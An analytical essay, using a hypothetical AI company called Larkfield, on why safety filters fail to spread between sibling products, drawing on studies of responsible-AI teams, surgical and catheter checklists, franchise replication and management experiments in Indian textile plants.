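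The researchers also interviewed a director at a large technology company, who said he had never needed to consult its fairness team. He explained that small teams couldn't keep auditing every product, and that "each team has its own standards and procedures". This is almost exactly the situation at Larkfield, where each product has somebody in charge but safeguards have no route from one product to another. The director thought this arrangement worked well and said that problems rarely surfaced, though critics had publicly accused the company of racial bias in its algorithms several times.

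Sometimes people do the work of connecting teams even though it isn't their job. In *Where Responsible AI meets Reality* (2020), 11 of the 26 practitioners interviewed said they worked on responsible AI outside their official roles. A common complaint was that such work "falls through the cracks due to role uncertainty". A volunteer can carry a safeguard to another team, but nobody is responsible for finding a replacement if the volunteer gets busy.

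### What reorganisations undo

Informal arrangements are especially vulnerable when a company reorganises its teams. Technology companies do this often, partly because they want to be able to change the organisation's direction as quickly as their software's. Several people told Ali and colleagues that these changes disrupted their work. One had three bosses during a three-month internship and couldn't access knowledge that might have stopped him from repeating projects others had already tried.

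Responsible-AI staff in the study usually had no authority to order changes, so they relied on relationships. They learned which manager would listen, who had influence on a team and how often they could ask an engineer for help. A reorganisation can undo a year of this work in a week. At Larkfield, a safety engineer might informally agree with the image team's manager to discuss every new chat safeguard. If the manager moves to another division, the arrangement ends without anyone deciding to end it, and nobody is assigned to restore it because it was never a formal role.

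The teams themselves may not last. *Minimum Viable Ethics* (2024) draws on interviews with people who did AI ethics work at eight technology companies. The researchers accepted anyone who had done such work in the previous three years, not only current staff, because they considered the teams "organizationally precarious" and turnover in the industry high. This judgment is not a measurement of how often companies dissolve such teams.

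Neither study followed a safeguard from one product to another. Their findings suggest that a transfer that depends on personal contacts will fail at some point, but they can't show how many safeguards companies have lost this way.

### Good practices that stayed in one team

*Barriers to GenAI Integration During Large-Scale Agile Transformation* (Moe, Berntzen and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to observing failed transfers, although the company in this case study uses AI tools and doesn't develop models for sale. The company is TV 2, a Nordic media company with about 1,000 employees. The study draws on interviews with 17 people in early 2026 and 260 answers to a staff survey from October 2025.

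In the survey, 82 per cent of respondents used AI at work, but people mostly learned by themselves, and successful practices rarely spread beyond individual teams and departments. In one editorial unit, 92 per cent of respondents used AI and 56 per cent used it daily. In another unit at the same company, 59 per cent used it and 18 per cent used it daily. Interviewees attributed this gap to different content and work cultures, so making someone responsible for spreading practices might not have closed much of it.

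Several interviewees wanted something like a transfer owner. A leader in a creative department asked for AI champions outside the technology department who could pass on methods that had already worked. Some people already had part of this job. One colleague led the work on AI agents, but a human resources leader said "she is a bit alone in this". A head of content development was assigned to build a common understanding of AI use across units. One interviewee said, "We cannot force people to use these tools". TV 2's experience suggests that naming a person isn't enough if that person lacks time, help or authority.

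Moe and colleagues also found obstacles such as too little time and disagreement about whether AI was any good. In one software team, an AI enthusiast and a sceptic fell out after AI-generated code was linked to a fault in a live system. The enthusiast stopped promoting AI projects and none of the team's planned trials went ahead, so someone responsible for transfers between teams would have had nothing to transfer from this one.

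The practices in the study were also ways of working faster or better. Employees have an immediate reason to copy a method that saves time, and one interviewee said an AI tool had saved seven hours. If even those methods stay local, a safeguard that takes extra time and mainly protects other people is probably less likely to spread on its own. This is an inference, because the study did not cover safeguards.

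### Three kinds of central team

The obvious remedy is to make a central safety team responsible for carrying safeguards from one product line to another, but such teams have very different powers. Larkfield's safety team could advise the product teams, block their launches or run a service that every product must use.

| Power of the central team | What it does with the self-harm filter | How the image tool might still go without |
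|---|---|---|
| Advises | Writes a guide and offers to help | The image team is too busy to read the guide |
| Can block a launch | Refuses to approve an image tool that has no filter | The tool launched before the filter existed |
| Supplies a shared service | Runs the filter on servers that every request should pass through | The tool uses an older route to the model, or the filter reads only text |

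Advice is the easiest kind of help to provide. In April 2025, Microsoft described a design toolkit with best practices, conversation cards and workshop materials to help product teams find and prioritise security weaknesses. It had tested the kit with 20 product teams and made it available to 22,000 employees. These figures measure how many people could use the advice, but not how many products changed as a result.

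Advice has the most effect on teams that already want it. The responsible-AI staff interviewed by Ali and colleagues worked closely with interested product teams and sometimes gave up on those that were indifferent or annoyed. That is understandable when time is limited, but it leaves the least careful teams with the least help. A central team might report dozens of successful consultations even though the team whose product most needed a filter never asked for one.

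A team that can block launches doesn't have to wait to be invited. OpenAI used this kind of block on a model when it required GPT-6 Astra to pass an alignment evaluation before its own staff could use it. For products, Microsoft has described a central group, the Artificial Generative Intelligence Safety and Security Organization, that leads security and safety reviews of AI development. Microsoft didn't specify in its announcement whether a product that fails a review can launch anyway, and if it can, the reviews are closer to advice.

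A launch review can block only products or changes that have not yet been released. Microsoft's consumer sign-in system had been running for two decades, so a launch review would not have caught its missing key rotation unless the system also had to pass again after major changes. The same applies to any product that was already on sale when another team invented a useful safeguard. Larkfield would also need to review its existing products periodically, perhaps through internal audit.

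The people who hold this power may also be reluctant to use it. A former ethics worker told Ali and colleagues that sometimes "no VP is willing to advocate for our team" when an ethical problem threatens a launch. Another left a company where he had started the AI ethics work because he expected to have to raise the alarm shortly before or after a launch, with no protection if he did. Ruster's *Responsible AI Practices* lists the power to act as one of four common barriers in the research on responsible AI, alongside modularity, and a formal veto won't remove that barrier if nobody dares to use it.

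A shared service removes most of the need for persuasion. With ten products and ten safeguards, separate hand-overs could require up to 90 conversations, while a shared service needs ten connections, one for each product. Microsoft took this approach after the 2023 attack by requiring its services to use standard identity libraries, which now check the type of key automatically. These libraries checked over 73 per cent of the enterprise sign-in tokens for Microsoft's own applications in September 2024, 90 per cent by April 2025 and over 94 per cent by that November.

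Even a requirement to use a service takes years to carry out. The last 6 per cent of tokens may come from the oldest or most unusual applications, where a flaw is most likely to go unnoticed. The figures count tokens, so a rarely used application barely affects them. Microsoft measured the enterprise system first and added consumer accounts only in its November 2025 report. It had introduced automatic key rotation in the same order.

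Engineers may also avoid a service that slows them down. Microsoft found that developers tend to work around security requirements that conflict with productivity, and concluded that each new standard should make developers' work easier as well as safer. That is hard for a content filter to do, because it adds delay and sometimes blocks harmless requests.

The most serious weakness is that a mistake in a shared service reaches every product that relies on it. In 2022 the mail developers trusted a shared library that did less than they thought, and the common source of key information allowed a consumer key to work on enterprise mail. A Larkfield filter on shared servers could fail in the same way. If it reads only text, the image team may see that all its requests pass through the filter and assume somebody is checking the pictures.

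## Whether a safeguard should be copied, adapted or left out

A shared service that every product must use would close many gaps, but it would also apply the same filter to products that may not need it. The first three explanations assume that the receiving team should have adopted the safeguard. The fourth is that the safeguard doesn't suit the second product, so the team was right to leave it out or build something different.

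### When an accurate filter is mostly wrong

Suppose Larkfield's chat team has a filter for requests that encourage eating disorders. It flags 99 per cent of harmful requests and 1 per cent of harmless ones. Of every million requests to the chat app, 1,000 are harmful. The filter flags 990 of these, along with 9,990 of the 999,000 harmless requests, so only about 9 per cent of the 10,980 flagged requests are harmful.

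Few people ask the coding agent about dieting. If one request in a million is harmful, the filter will probably catch it, but it will also flag about 10,000 of the harmless ones, so only about one flag in 10,000 will be correct.

| Harmful requests per million | Correct alarms | False alarms | Share of alarms that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 9,900 | 9,900 | 50% |
| 1,000 | 990 | 9,990 | 9% |
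| 100 | 99 | 9,999 | 1% |
| 1 | 0.99 | 10,000 | 0.01% |

The filter's error rates are the same in every row, and only the mix of requests changes. If a reviewer needs two minutes per alarm, the chat team would spend about 22 minutes on review for each harmful request it finds. The coding agent team would spend about 337 hours, or two months of one person's work.

Whether two months is too much depends on the harm. It is far too much for catching one message about crash diets that the model would probably have refused anyway, but it would be easily justified for a filter with the same error rates that looked for people building biological weapons.

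Larkfield could also send flagged requests to a second, slower check before anyone reads them. If that check had the same error rates as the first and its errors were independent, it would keep 980 of the chat app's 990 correct alarms and only about 100 of the 9,990 false ones, so about 91 per cent of the remaining alarms would be correct. Two filters trained on similar data probably make errors on the same phrases, so the real improvement would be smaller. In the coding agent, even a fully independent second check would leave about 100 false alarms for each correct one.

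The weak point in the coding agent team's argument is its estimate that one request in a million is harmful. A team that has never run the filter doesn't know how many harmful requests it gets, and reading a random sample may not be enough to find out. If reviewers read 10,000 requests and find nothing harmful, the true rate could still be as high as 300 per million. (The usual rule of thumb divides 3 by the sample size to get an upper limit with 95 per cent confidence.) At that rate, about 3 per cent of the filter's alarms would be correct, roughly 300 times the share the team claimed.

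It is more efficient to run the filter for a while without blocking anything and read some of what it flags. If reviewers read 1,000 flagged requests and find nothing harmful, at most about 0.3 per cent of flagged requests are harmful, or about 30 per million requests overall. This limit is ten times lower than the earlier one, and reviewers read only a tenth as many requests to reach it. The estimate assumes that the filter catches harmful requests as well in the agent as in chat, which tests of public filters on agent records give some reason to doubt.

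### The case for copying exactly

If a product does need the safeguard, some management researchers advise copying what works without trying to improve it in the process. Their advice is based on businesses such as fast-food chains, which grow by opening many copies of the same outlet. Winter and Szulanski (2001), in *Replication as Strategy*, divided this growth into two phases. The company first experiments until it has a business model that works, then stabilises the model and reproduces it on a large scale. A successful outlet can serve as a template for new ones.

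The argument for copying a safeguard exactly rests on causal ambiguity, meaning that nobody knows which parts of the original matter until the copy works. Larkfield's chat team, say, has two people read every borderline message, updates its list of slang each Monday and lets reviewers overrule the filter. The image team adopts this routine but uses one reader, updates the list monthly and doesn't let reviewers overrule anything. Harmful pictures get through. Any of the three changes could be to blame, or two of them together, or the difference between pictures and text. If the team had copied the routine exactly, it could have ruled out all three changes.

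*The Replication Dilemma Unravelled* (D'Adderio, 2014) adds that changes to a complex practice can interact in ways that are hard to trace, which makes the original less useful for working out what went wrong. For the same reason, *Getting It Right the Second Time* (Szulanski and Winter, 2002) advised managers to make no changes until the copy was running.

Many scholars had recommended adapting practices somewhat to local conditions, and adapting them more when the two locations differed more. Jensen and Szulanski (2004), in *Stickiness and the adaptation of organizational practices in cross-border knowledge transfers*, tested part of this advice on 122 transfers inside companies. Survey respondents reported how much the recipient had changed the practice and what trouble arose during the transfer. Jensen and Szulanski then estimated the relationship with structural equation modelling, which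 analyses several survey measures together. Contrary to their expectation, transfers across borders were stickier, meaning more difficult, when recipients adapted the practice more.

The result supports exact copying less strongly than it first appears to. Szulanski's 1996 survey also covered 122 transfers, and both papers give software development procedures as an example of the practices, so the result probably comes from a second analysis of the same data. The adaptation scale also included whether the recipient had made "unnecessary modifications" and whether it had gone against experts' advice, and a scale that counts bad changes is likely to be associated with trouble. Another item was whether the recipient's environment had turned out to be different and forced unforeseen changes, in which case the difficulty may have come before the adaptation.

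Jensen and Szulanski also measured how hard the transfer was, not how well the practice worked in later years. A filter could be hard to adapt and still protect people better than an exact copy would.

*Reproducing Knowledge* (Winter, Szulanski and colleagues, 2012) measured survival, which is a more useful outcome. It followed the units of a large franchise over time and examined whether those that departed from the template were more likely to fail. D'Adderio cites it for the conclusion that modifying a complex, poorly understood formula can damage performance. But outlets of one franchise sell similar products to similar customers, which is not true of a chat app and a coding agent.

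### The case for adapting

Exact copying also has drawbacks. A company that freezes its template, sometimes for years, postpones improvements and adjustments to local conditions, and the people who have to use the copy may resist it. D'Adderio expected these problems to be greatest in complex, fast-changing technology, and spent three years observing an electronics company as it transferred production of a computer server between locations. The company's staff kept one set of routines for staying aligned with the original and another for improving it, and changed the balance between them over time.

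Larkfield could do something similar by running two versions of the chat filter in the image tool, one with the chat team's settings and one that the image team can change. Whenever the changed version makes a mistake, the team can check what the original would have done with the same request.

Even retail chains don't always copy exactly. In *Tracking a Moving Arrow Core*, a 2009 post on the blog Organizations and Markets, a co-author of a study of IKEA argued that the company had not first perfected a template and then frozen it. Some researchers think that a firm has to redesign a practice before introducing it to a completely new setting. In *Redesigning routines for replication*, Gupta, Hoopes and Knott studied one such redesign, which failed.

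People who work on AI mostly complain that safeguards are adapted too little. More than 100 of the 161 studies that Deng and colleagues reviewed found responsible-AI tools and guidelines too abstract for real products. *Tinker, Tailor, Configure, Customize*, by Madaio, Chen and colleagues (2024), best describes what adapting such a tool or guideline involves. They interviewed 13 practitioners from seven organisations, mostly large technology companies, for about an hour each. The participants thought aloud as they customised a general fairness checklist, which some of the researchers had developed earlier, for their own work.

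Some of the changes were simple. A data science manager in healthcare described adding a rule on medical privacy to an off-the-shelf list. Other participants wanted to skip stages that didn't apply or regroup the items by theme. Turning an item into a task was harder. Under one item, teams consider who the system will give power to or take power from. A policy adviser loved the question but expected whoever received it to ask, "Well, what do I do about that?"

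Somebody also had to decide which tasks were urgent, who should do them and when an item counted as finished. Most participants assumed that a product or project manager would customise the list, but few knew who could approve the result. One said, "we don't have a clear owner of this". If nobody is responsible for adapting a safeguard, a team may leave it out for that reason but appear to have rejected it as unsuitable.

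Several participants also said that arguing over which items to keep when adapting the list made colleagues more aware of possible harms and gave them a common vocabulary for later discussions. A team that receives a finished filter misses these benefits. But Madaio and colleagues ask how far a team can change such a resource before it no longer reflects what its designers intended, and they don't have an answer.

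The checklist study was small, relied partly on memory and recruited people through personal networks. It also didn't measure whether an adapted checklist prevents more harm than an unadapted one. An important difference from the research on franchises is that a general checklist comes with no working example to copy exactly, whereas Larkfield's image team can visit the chat team and watch its filter at work.

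But a working example can mislead a team that overestimates how similar two products are. Madaio and colleagues describe a team that filled in a documentation template for one dataset, then modified the completed version for another dataset it thought was similar. The first version lacked sections that turned out to be highly relevant to the second dataset, and the team left them out again.

### Catheter infections in Michigan and England

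Healthcare researchers have measured whether patients did better after hospitals adopted a safety practice. Nobody seems to have done the same for a safeguard moved between AI products. The best-known healthcare case concerns central venous catheters, tubes that doctors place in a large vein and along which bacteria can enter the blood. *Sustaining reductions in catheter related bloodstream infections in Michigan intensive care units*, a follow-up study, cites estimates of 82,000 such infections and up to 28,000 resulting deaths a year in American intensive care units.

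*An Intervention to Decrease Catheter-Related Bloodstream Infections in the ICU* (Pronovost, Needham and colleagues, 2006) describes a programme that asked intensive care units in Michigan to adopt five procedures. Staff were to wash their hands, cover the patient and themselves with sterile barriers, clean the skin with the disinfectant chlorhexidine, avoid inserting catheters in the groin where possible and remove catheters that the patient no longer needed. None of these procedures was new, but the programme added a checklist, regular reports of each unit's infection rate and a good deal of organised support.

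Of the 108 units that agreed to take part, 103 reported data, covering 375,757 catheter-days (one catheter-day is one patient with a catheter for one day). Pronovost and colleagues reported that the median rate fell from 2.7 infections per 1,000 catheter-days to zero within three months. At least half the units therefore had no infections in that period, though others may still have had them. The mean rate fell from 7.7 to 1.4 after 16 to 18 months.

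According to *Optimising the community-based approach to healthcare improvement*, the programme required every team to carry out a standard set of measures but let each team choose the order and make small changes, such as to the format of the forms. Each team included a senior manager, an infection-control specialist, a doctor and a nurse. Team leaders received training through conference calls, coaching and two state-wide meetings a year. A hospital that copied only the checklist would have left out most of these elements.

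The study had no comparison group, so it can't separate the effect of the five procedures from the effects of everything else that changed. Pronovost accepted that the extra attention to infections might have produced the improvement. In an accompanying editorial, the doctors Richard Wenzel and Michael Edmond still thought hospitals should adopt the procedures widely, because they cost so little. Spain later ran a similar programme in 192 units, and *Trends in the epidemiology of catheter-related bloodstream infections* credits it with halving the risk of infection in 18 months.

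England tried to repeat the result between 2009 and 2011 in a programme called Matching Michigan, which Bion, Richardson and colleagues (2013) evaluated in a paper of the same name. Units joined in four groups at different times, so the researchers could check whether infections fell faster after each group's training. In adult units the mean rate fell 60 per cent, from 3.7 to 1.48 infections per 1,000 catheter-days. But the decline didn't speed up after the training, and infections that patients had caught before reaching intensive care fell in parallel. The researchers concluded that the drop was probably part of a wider improvement in English hospitals.

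For *Explaining Matching Michigan*, ethnographers conducted 98 interviews and studied 19 units, 17 of them in the programme. They found that the programme had added little because staff in all the units they observed, including the two outside it, already knew the recommended procedures and widely used them. Handwashing was consistently good, and staff routinely cleaned patients' skin with chlorhexidine. The programme had little impact in 11 of the 17 participating units, where the main or only response was to set up a system for counting infections.

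Most units in England had the procedures before the programme began, so England's experience is poor evidence that the procedures don't work. It is better evidence that people can credit a programme with a practice that had already spread without it. The ethnographers also considered the "decline effect", the tendency of impressive early results to shrink when other people repeat the work.

The size of the improvement is uncertain too. *Bloodstream Infections in Critical Care Units in England*, a later paper on national infection figures, cites the 60 per cent drop but notes that units varied substantially in how they detected, diagnosed and reported infections. A unit that takes fewer blood samples will find fewer infections. England later set up a standardised surveillance system.

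An AI company could make the same mistake. If Larkfield added a filter to its image tool in March and complaints had halved by June, the filter might have caused the drop, or a new version of the model released in April might have. To find out, Larkfield could switch the filter on for a quarter of its users at a time, much as England enrolled its units in groups. If complaints fell equally among users who didn't have the filter yet, something else caused the drop.

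### Surgical checklists

The World Health Organization's surgical checklist has 19 items. The team pauses to go through them before anaesthesia, before the first cut and before the patient leaves the operating room. Haynes, Weiser and colleagues (2009) tested it at eight hospitals, from Seattle to Ifakara in Tanzania, and reported the results in *A Surgical Safety Checklist to Reduce Morbidity and Mortality in a Global Population*. They compared 3,733 patients before the hospitals introduced the checklist with 3,955 afterwards. The death rate fell from 1.5 to 0.8 per cent, and the complication rate from 11 to 7 per cent.

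Hospitals could translate the list and adapt it to how their staff worked, so this wasn't exact copying either. The study again had no comparison group, and staff knew researchers were watching. The fall in deaths was statistically significant only at the hospitals in poorer countries, where the rate went from 2.1 to 1 per cent.

The researchers tracked six safety steps, such as giving antibiotics on time. The share of patients who received all six rose from 34 to 57 per cent, so staff still missed at least one step for more than four patients in ten. This makes it hard to know what worked. If the checklist did nearly halve deaths, it may have done so partly by getting people to talk to each other, and a hospital that copied only the written checklist could have missed that benefit.

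A much larger test came from Ontario, which required its hospitals to report publicly, from July 2010, how often they used a surgical checklist. In *Introduction of Surgical Safety Checklists in Ontario, Canada*, Urbach, Govindarajan and colleagues (2014) compared the three months before and after each of 101 hospitals adopted a checklist. Together, the hospitals performed over 100,000 operations in each period.

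| | Eight hospitals (Haynes and colleagues) | Ontario (Urbach and colleagues) |
|---|---|---|
| Operations before and after | 3,733 and 3,955 | 109,341 and 106,370 |
| Deaths | 1.5% to 0.8% | 0.71% to 0.65% |
| Complications | 11.0% to 7.0% | 3.86% to 3.82% |
| Statistically significant | Both | Neither |

After statistical adjustment, Ontario's figures are compatible with anything from a 20 per cent reduction in the odds of death to a 3 per cent increase, so the checklist may still have helped. The study could have missed a 10 per cent reduction, which would save many lives. But the figures make a near halving very unlikely in Ontario, where fewer patients were dying in the first place.

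Lucian Leape, a surgeon and patient-safety researcher, argued in an editorial published with the study that the most likely reason for the result was that staff weren't really using the checklist, even though hospitals reported that they almost always did. Three months may also be too short for surgeons to change their habits. These objections are reasonable, but anyone can explain away a disappointing result by saying that people didn't use the checklist properly. To test Leape's explanation, someone would have to watch operations and compare hospitals where teams really use the list with hospitals where they only tick the boxes.

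Neither pair of studies compared exact copies with adapted ones, so they don't show which works better. The Michigan programme and the eight-hospital study both kept the central steps fixed, let hospitals adjust the form and gave local teams a lot of help. That is a sensible starting point for moving a safeguard from one AI product to another, although this is an inference from medicine.

### A test for a justified omission

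When a product lacks a safeguard that a sibling product has, someone has to find out whether the team chose to leave it out or never got round to adding it. An omission is justified, rather than neglectful, if the team recorded the decision, stated how the risk differs, provided an equivalent protection and set a review date. Here is that test applied to Larkfield's coding agent, which has no eating-disorder filter, and its image tool, which has no self-harm filter.

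| Part of the test | Coding agent | Image tool |
|---|---|---|
| Recorded decision | Signed in March by the product manager and a safety engineer from another team | None |
| Stated difference in risk | At most about 30 harmful requests per million, against 1,000 in chat | "Our users are mostly designers" |
| Equivalent protection | The model refuses such requests, and the team has tested this in the agent | The model refuses in chat, but nobody has tested it with pictures |
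| Review date | September, or earlier if the agent gets a general chat mode | None |

The record should include who made the decision and when. It helps if someone outside the product team also signs it, because a team that bears little of the loss from a scandal will find it easy to believe the risk is small.

A team that adapts or leaves out a safeguard because its product carries a different risk should describe the difference specifically enough for someone to check. For example, a team might leave a self-harm safeguard out of a tool because its users are designers. The users may well be designers, but designers can harm themselves too, and the team hasn't estimated how many harmful requests the tool receives. A team can also have a good reason to treat a safeguard differently if false alarms would be more disruptive in its product, such as by interrupting an agent halfway through a long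 task. It should still say how much harm it expects to let through.

An equivalent protection can use different technology. An image team might decide that a text filter is useless for pictures and check the finished image instead, which could well work better than a copy of the filter. The substitute needs to address the same harm, and someone needs to have tested it in that product. If the remaining risk is close to zero, the model's ordinary refusals may be enough.

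A review date is necessary because products change. A coding agent that starts answering general questions will get different requests, and the figure of 30 per million will then be out of date. The date also gives someone a reason to revisit the decision before anything goes wrong.

OpenAI's decision not to apply its misalignment monitoring in Chat Completions passes the first two parts of the test, because OpenAI published the decision and a specific technical reason for it. That reason depends on the current interface, so the decision also needs a review date. OpenAI's treatment of teenagers who use other companies' apps is a less clear case, because the written policies it offers as a substitute don't protect anyone until a developer adopts them.

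Grok's app had an age question but its website did not, and that difference is much harder to defend. There is no public record that xAI decided to leave the question out, and it is hard to see what difference in risk the company could have cited, since the website was, if anything, riskier for teenagers than the app. xAI may have internal documents that explain the omission, but unless they emerge, neglect seems more likely.

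A team could also pass the test on paper without much thought. The makers of the Therac-25 could probably have filled in most of it, including an unjustified risk figure. Anyone reviewing a decision to leave out a safeguard should therefore ask to see the test or count behind each answer, and should treat the decision as unfinished if any are missing.

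## Which explanation the evidence favours

When a team can't justify leaving a safeguard out, the remaining explanations are a lack of knowledge, weak incentives and an ownership gap. Each predicts that a different remedy will work, and researchers have tried versions of some of them in factories, multinational companies and hospitals. Their results favour the knowledge explanation for transfers that have already begun. But the most important knowledge was how to make a practice work in a new place, and a training course seems to teach little of that.

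### What each remedy should achieve

If knowledge is the obstacle, Larkfield can get its self-harm filter into the image tool by training the image team or lending it an engineer, without changing any bonuses. If motive is the obstacle, changing the team's rewards or charging lawsuits to its budget should be enough, because a team that wants the filter will find out how to run it. If an ownership gap is the obstacle, naming one responsible person should work even if the team's knowledge and pay stay the same.

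These predictions are easy to test only if there is a single obstacle. Suppose a transfer succeeds only when the receiving team knows how to adopt the practice, wants to, and has someone to start the work. If each condition holds half the time, independently of the others, one transfer in eight succeeds. A company could have the same success rate if every team was willing and had someone to start the work, but only one team in eight knew how.

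| What the company fixes | Success if only knowledge is scarce | Success if all three are scarce |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 12.5% | 12.5% |
| Knowledge | 100% | 25% |
| Incentives | 12.5% | 25% |
| Ownership | 12.5% | 25% |
| Knowledge and ownership | 100% | 50% |
| All three | 100% | 100% |

A remedy that helps a little is weak evidence against the explanation behind it. In the right-hand column, training doubles the number of successful transfers, but three quarters still fail. A manager might conclude that training doesn't work and try bonuses next, with the same disappointing result. If a remedy fixed nearly everything, and the company changed nothing else at the same time, that would be strong evidence for its explanation.

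### Transfers between units of multinational companies

*Factors of stickiness in transfers of know-how between MNC units* (Montazemi, Pittaway and colleagues, 2012) is a meta-analysis that pools 31 datasets covering 10,432 transfers into subsidiaries of multinational companies from their headquarters or sister units. It estimates the average effect of each condition on a transfer's success, with the other conditions held constant. Success is measured by how far the receiving unit used the new know-how in its own practices.

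| Condition | Effect | What the original studies asked about |
|---|---|---|
| Social ties between the units | 0.31 | How many direct contacts staff had and how often they talked |
| Shared vision | 0.31 | Whether the units had common goals and values |
| Trust in the source | 0.25 | Whether the source kept its obligations and avoided opportunism |
| The receiving unit's existing knowledge | 0.23 | Whether it could interpret and understand the know-how |
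| Pay | Not tested | Too few studies had usable data |

The effects, like those calculated from Szulanski's survey, are in standard deviations. The four conditions together explained 30 per cent of the differences between receiving units. Pay, responsibility (which the model did not include) and measurement error could explain much of the other 70 per cent.

Knowledge ranks last among the four effects, whereas it ranked first in Szulanski's survey. The two results conflict less than they seem to, because Szulanski counted poor communication between units as a knowledge problem, and by that definition social ties are part of the knowledge explanation too. The differences between the four effects are also modest, and the original studies' results varied about as much as the researchers' method allows before pooling them becomes doubtful.

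A shared vision is harder to count as evidence for the knowledge explanation, because a unit with the same goals as the source has a reason to adopt the source's practice. Montazemi and colleagues themselves argue that ties, trust and common values make people want to cooperate. Their results therefore count against the view that motive hardly matters, but they do not cover bonuses, the kind of motive a company can change most quickly.

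Individual studies of pay reviewed by Montazemi and colleagues have mixed results. Gupta and Govindarajan found in 2000 that tying a subsidiary manager's pay to results had no significant effect on the know-how the subsidiary took in or passed on. Fey and Furu found in 2008 that subsidiaries shared more know-how when their manager's pay depended on the whole company's performance. Minbaeva found that same year that units took in more know-how when performance pay covered all their employees.

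Minbaeva's result may not apply to safeguards. Paying employees for their own unit's performance gives them a reason to copy a method that raises its sales, but also a reason to refuse a filter that lowers those sales, even if the filter protects the rest of the company.

An earlier, broader meta-analysis, *Inter- and Intra-organizational knowledge transfer* (Van Wijk, Jansen and Lyles, 2008), covered transfers both within and between organisations and checked whether the two differed. It sorted the possible causes into features of the knowledge, the organisation and the network of relationships. Those categories don't match the three explanations here, since a badly designed bonus and a missing transfer owner would both be features of the organisation.

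According to Grossman (2011), a review of research on workplace training, van Wijk and colleagues found a correlation of only 0.22 between knowledge transfer and performance, after correcting for measurement error. Squaring the correlation gives about 0.05, so the amount of knowledge organisations transferred was associated with about 5 per cent of the variation in their performance. If safeguards behave like other practices, the number of an AI company's products that have received a filter is only loosely related to the number of people the filter protects.

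Grossman also describes a gap between what employees learn in training and what they later do. In another meta-analysis, the measured effect of training was substantially smaller for behaviour at work than for learning. The image team could pass a test on the chat filter and still go back to its old routine.

### The textile plants in India

In all the studies in these meta-analyses that compare existing units, the units with good contacts or strong knowledge may also differ in other ways. Experiments avoid this problem but are rare inside companies. *Does Management Matter* (Bloom, Eifert and colleagues, 2013) reports one at large textile firms in India, which gave free consulting to randomly chosen plants.

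The experiment covered 17 firms. A longer working version, also titled *Does management matter*, describes how consultants first examined 14 treatment plants and 6 control plants, then spent four months helping only the treatment plants adopt 38 practices. These included recording defects, tracking stock and servicing machines before they broke down. The consultants kept visiting the control plants to collect data, so their presence alone couldn't explain a difference between the groups.

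Treatment plants' use of the practices rose by an average of about 38 percentage points, and productivity rose 17 per cent in the first year. The firms had apparently been missing a profitable investment, because the changes themselves cost less than $3,000 per firm and the working version estimated the extra profit at around $228,000. The owners wouldn't show the researchers their accounts, so that figure is inferred from fewer defects, less stock and higher output.

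Every two months, the consultants recorded why each plant had not adopted each missing practice. They asked in turn whether something outside the firm prevented it, whether the managers had heard of it, whether the plant could do it with its existing staff and equipment, and whether the owner thought it would pay. At the start, about 15 per cent of the practices were missing because nobody at the firm knew they existed, and mistaken beliefs about whether a practice was worth doing accounted for slightly over 45 per cent of the non-adoption.

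Many owners said their quality was so good that they did not need to record defects, although it was very poor by international standards. Larkfield's image team could make the same mistake about self-harm, because a product with no filter and no monitoring produces no record of harmful requests.

The consultants could quickly tell firms that a practice existed, but changing an owner's opinion of it took longer and required a demonstration inside the plant. They usually tried preventive maintenance on a few machines first, and the factory extended it to the rest once it had worked. Success with one practice also made owners more willing to trust the consultants about others.

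This is the best evidence for the knowledge explanation. However, the consultants who supplied the knowledge also recorded the reasons, and a consultant who believes in preventive maintenance will tend to classify an owner's disagreement as a mistake. The productivity gains suggest that the consultants were mostly right, but some owners may have had sound objections to particular practices.

Besides teaching, the consultants were responsible for introducing the 38 practices at each treatment plant and checking on them for four months. The experiment therefore removed the lack of knowledge and the ownership gap together, so it can't establish which change produced the results. It belongs in the row for fixing both in the table of remedies above.

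### What happened in the firms' other plants

Some of the firms had plants outside the experiment, and the owners copied the practices to those plants extensively. *Do Management Interventions Last* (Bloom, Mahajan and colleagues, 2020) found that nine years after the experiment, many practices had spread within firms but few had spread between them.

This is the most encouraging result in the research for sibling products, because a practice that worked in one part of a firm spread to parts that had not been randomly assigned help. But each firm had an owner who had seen the practice succeed, collected the profit from every plant and could order any plant to change. At Larkfield, only the chief executive is in that position, and they may not know which filters each product has.

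Even these owners often took several months to act once they were convinced. They already worked an average of 68 hours a week, and some put decisions off. More information or money would not have helped much, but someone else with the time and authority to carry out the change might have.

The follow-up found a similar problem over the longer term. After nine years, the treatment plants had dropped about half of the practices they had adopted, although they still used many more of them than the control plants did. Two of the most common reasons were that managers had left and that directors lacked time. Both fit the ownership explanation better than the other explanations. A plant that had run a practice for years knew how to do it, and the practice was presumably still profitable, but the person who had kept it going had left.

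The experiment also suggests one way to free up an owner's time. Owners of plants that improved handed more decisions to their plant managers, although the consultants had given no advice about this. The working version attributes this largely to better monitoring, because an owner with daily figures on stock and output can notice theft or neglect without being at the factory. Larkfield's chief executive might likewise find it easier to delegate safeguard transfers with regular reports on which filters are running and how often they block something.

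### Learning to operate differently

Surgeons and nurses at top hospitals rarely lack general competence, so comparing hospitals where a technique succeeds with those where it fails is a good way to learn what else a team needs. *Disrupted Routines* (Edmondson, Bohmer and Pisano, 2001) studied 16 hospitals that were adopting a less invasive form of heart surgery. The surgeon usually closes the aorta, the body's main artery, with a clamp, but in the new operation the team threads a balloon into it instead. The surgeon can't see or feel the balloon and has to rely on colleagues watching monitors. A nurse or technician who notices it moving must interrupt the surgeon, which the old routine seldom required.

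The researchers conducted 165 interviews and ranked the hospitals by how well they had established the technique, using data on all 669 operations from each hospital's first six months with it. Every hospital had received the same three-day training, according to HospiMedica's *Teamwork Helps Surgeons Learn Procedures Faster* (2001), a trade report on a companion study. But their results differed sharply, so the training was not enough on its own. Success also did not depend on a hospital's size, resources, academic status or support from senior management, though these hospitals were all good and may have been too similar for such effects to show.

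The more successful hospitals learned as teams. They chose and motivated the members, held a full rehearsal, tried the technique on patients and reviewed the results together before the next cases. They also had more psychological safety, a team's shared belief that nobody will punish a member for a well-meant risk, such as questioning a superior.

| Seen during the hospital's early operations | Seven most successful hospitals | Seven least successful hospitals |
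|---|---|---|
| Psychological safety | 7 | 2 |
| Active coaching by the surgeon | 7 | 1 |

If psychological safety had nothing to do with success, all seven of the most successful of these 14 hospitals would land in the psychologically safe group by chance only about once in 95 tries. Edmondson and colleagues did not run such tests because they considered the sample too small, and they called their ideas speculative. The interviews may also show that success made people feel safer, since people find it easier to speak up in a team whose operations are going well.

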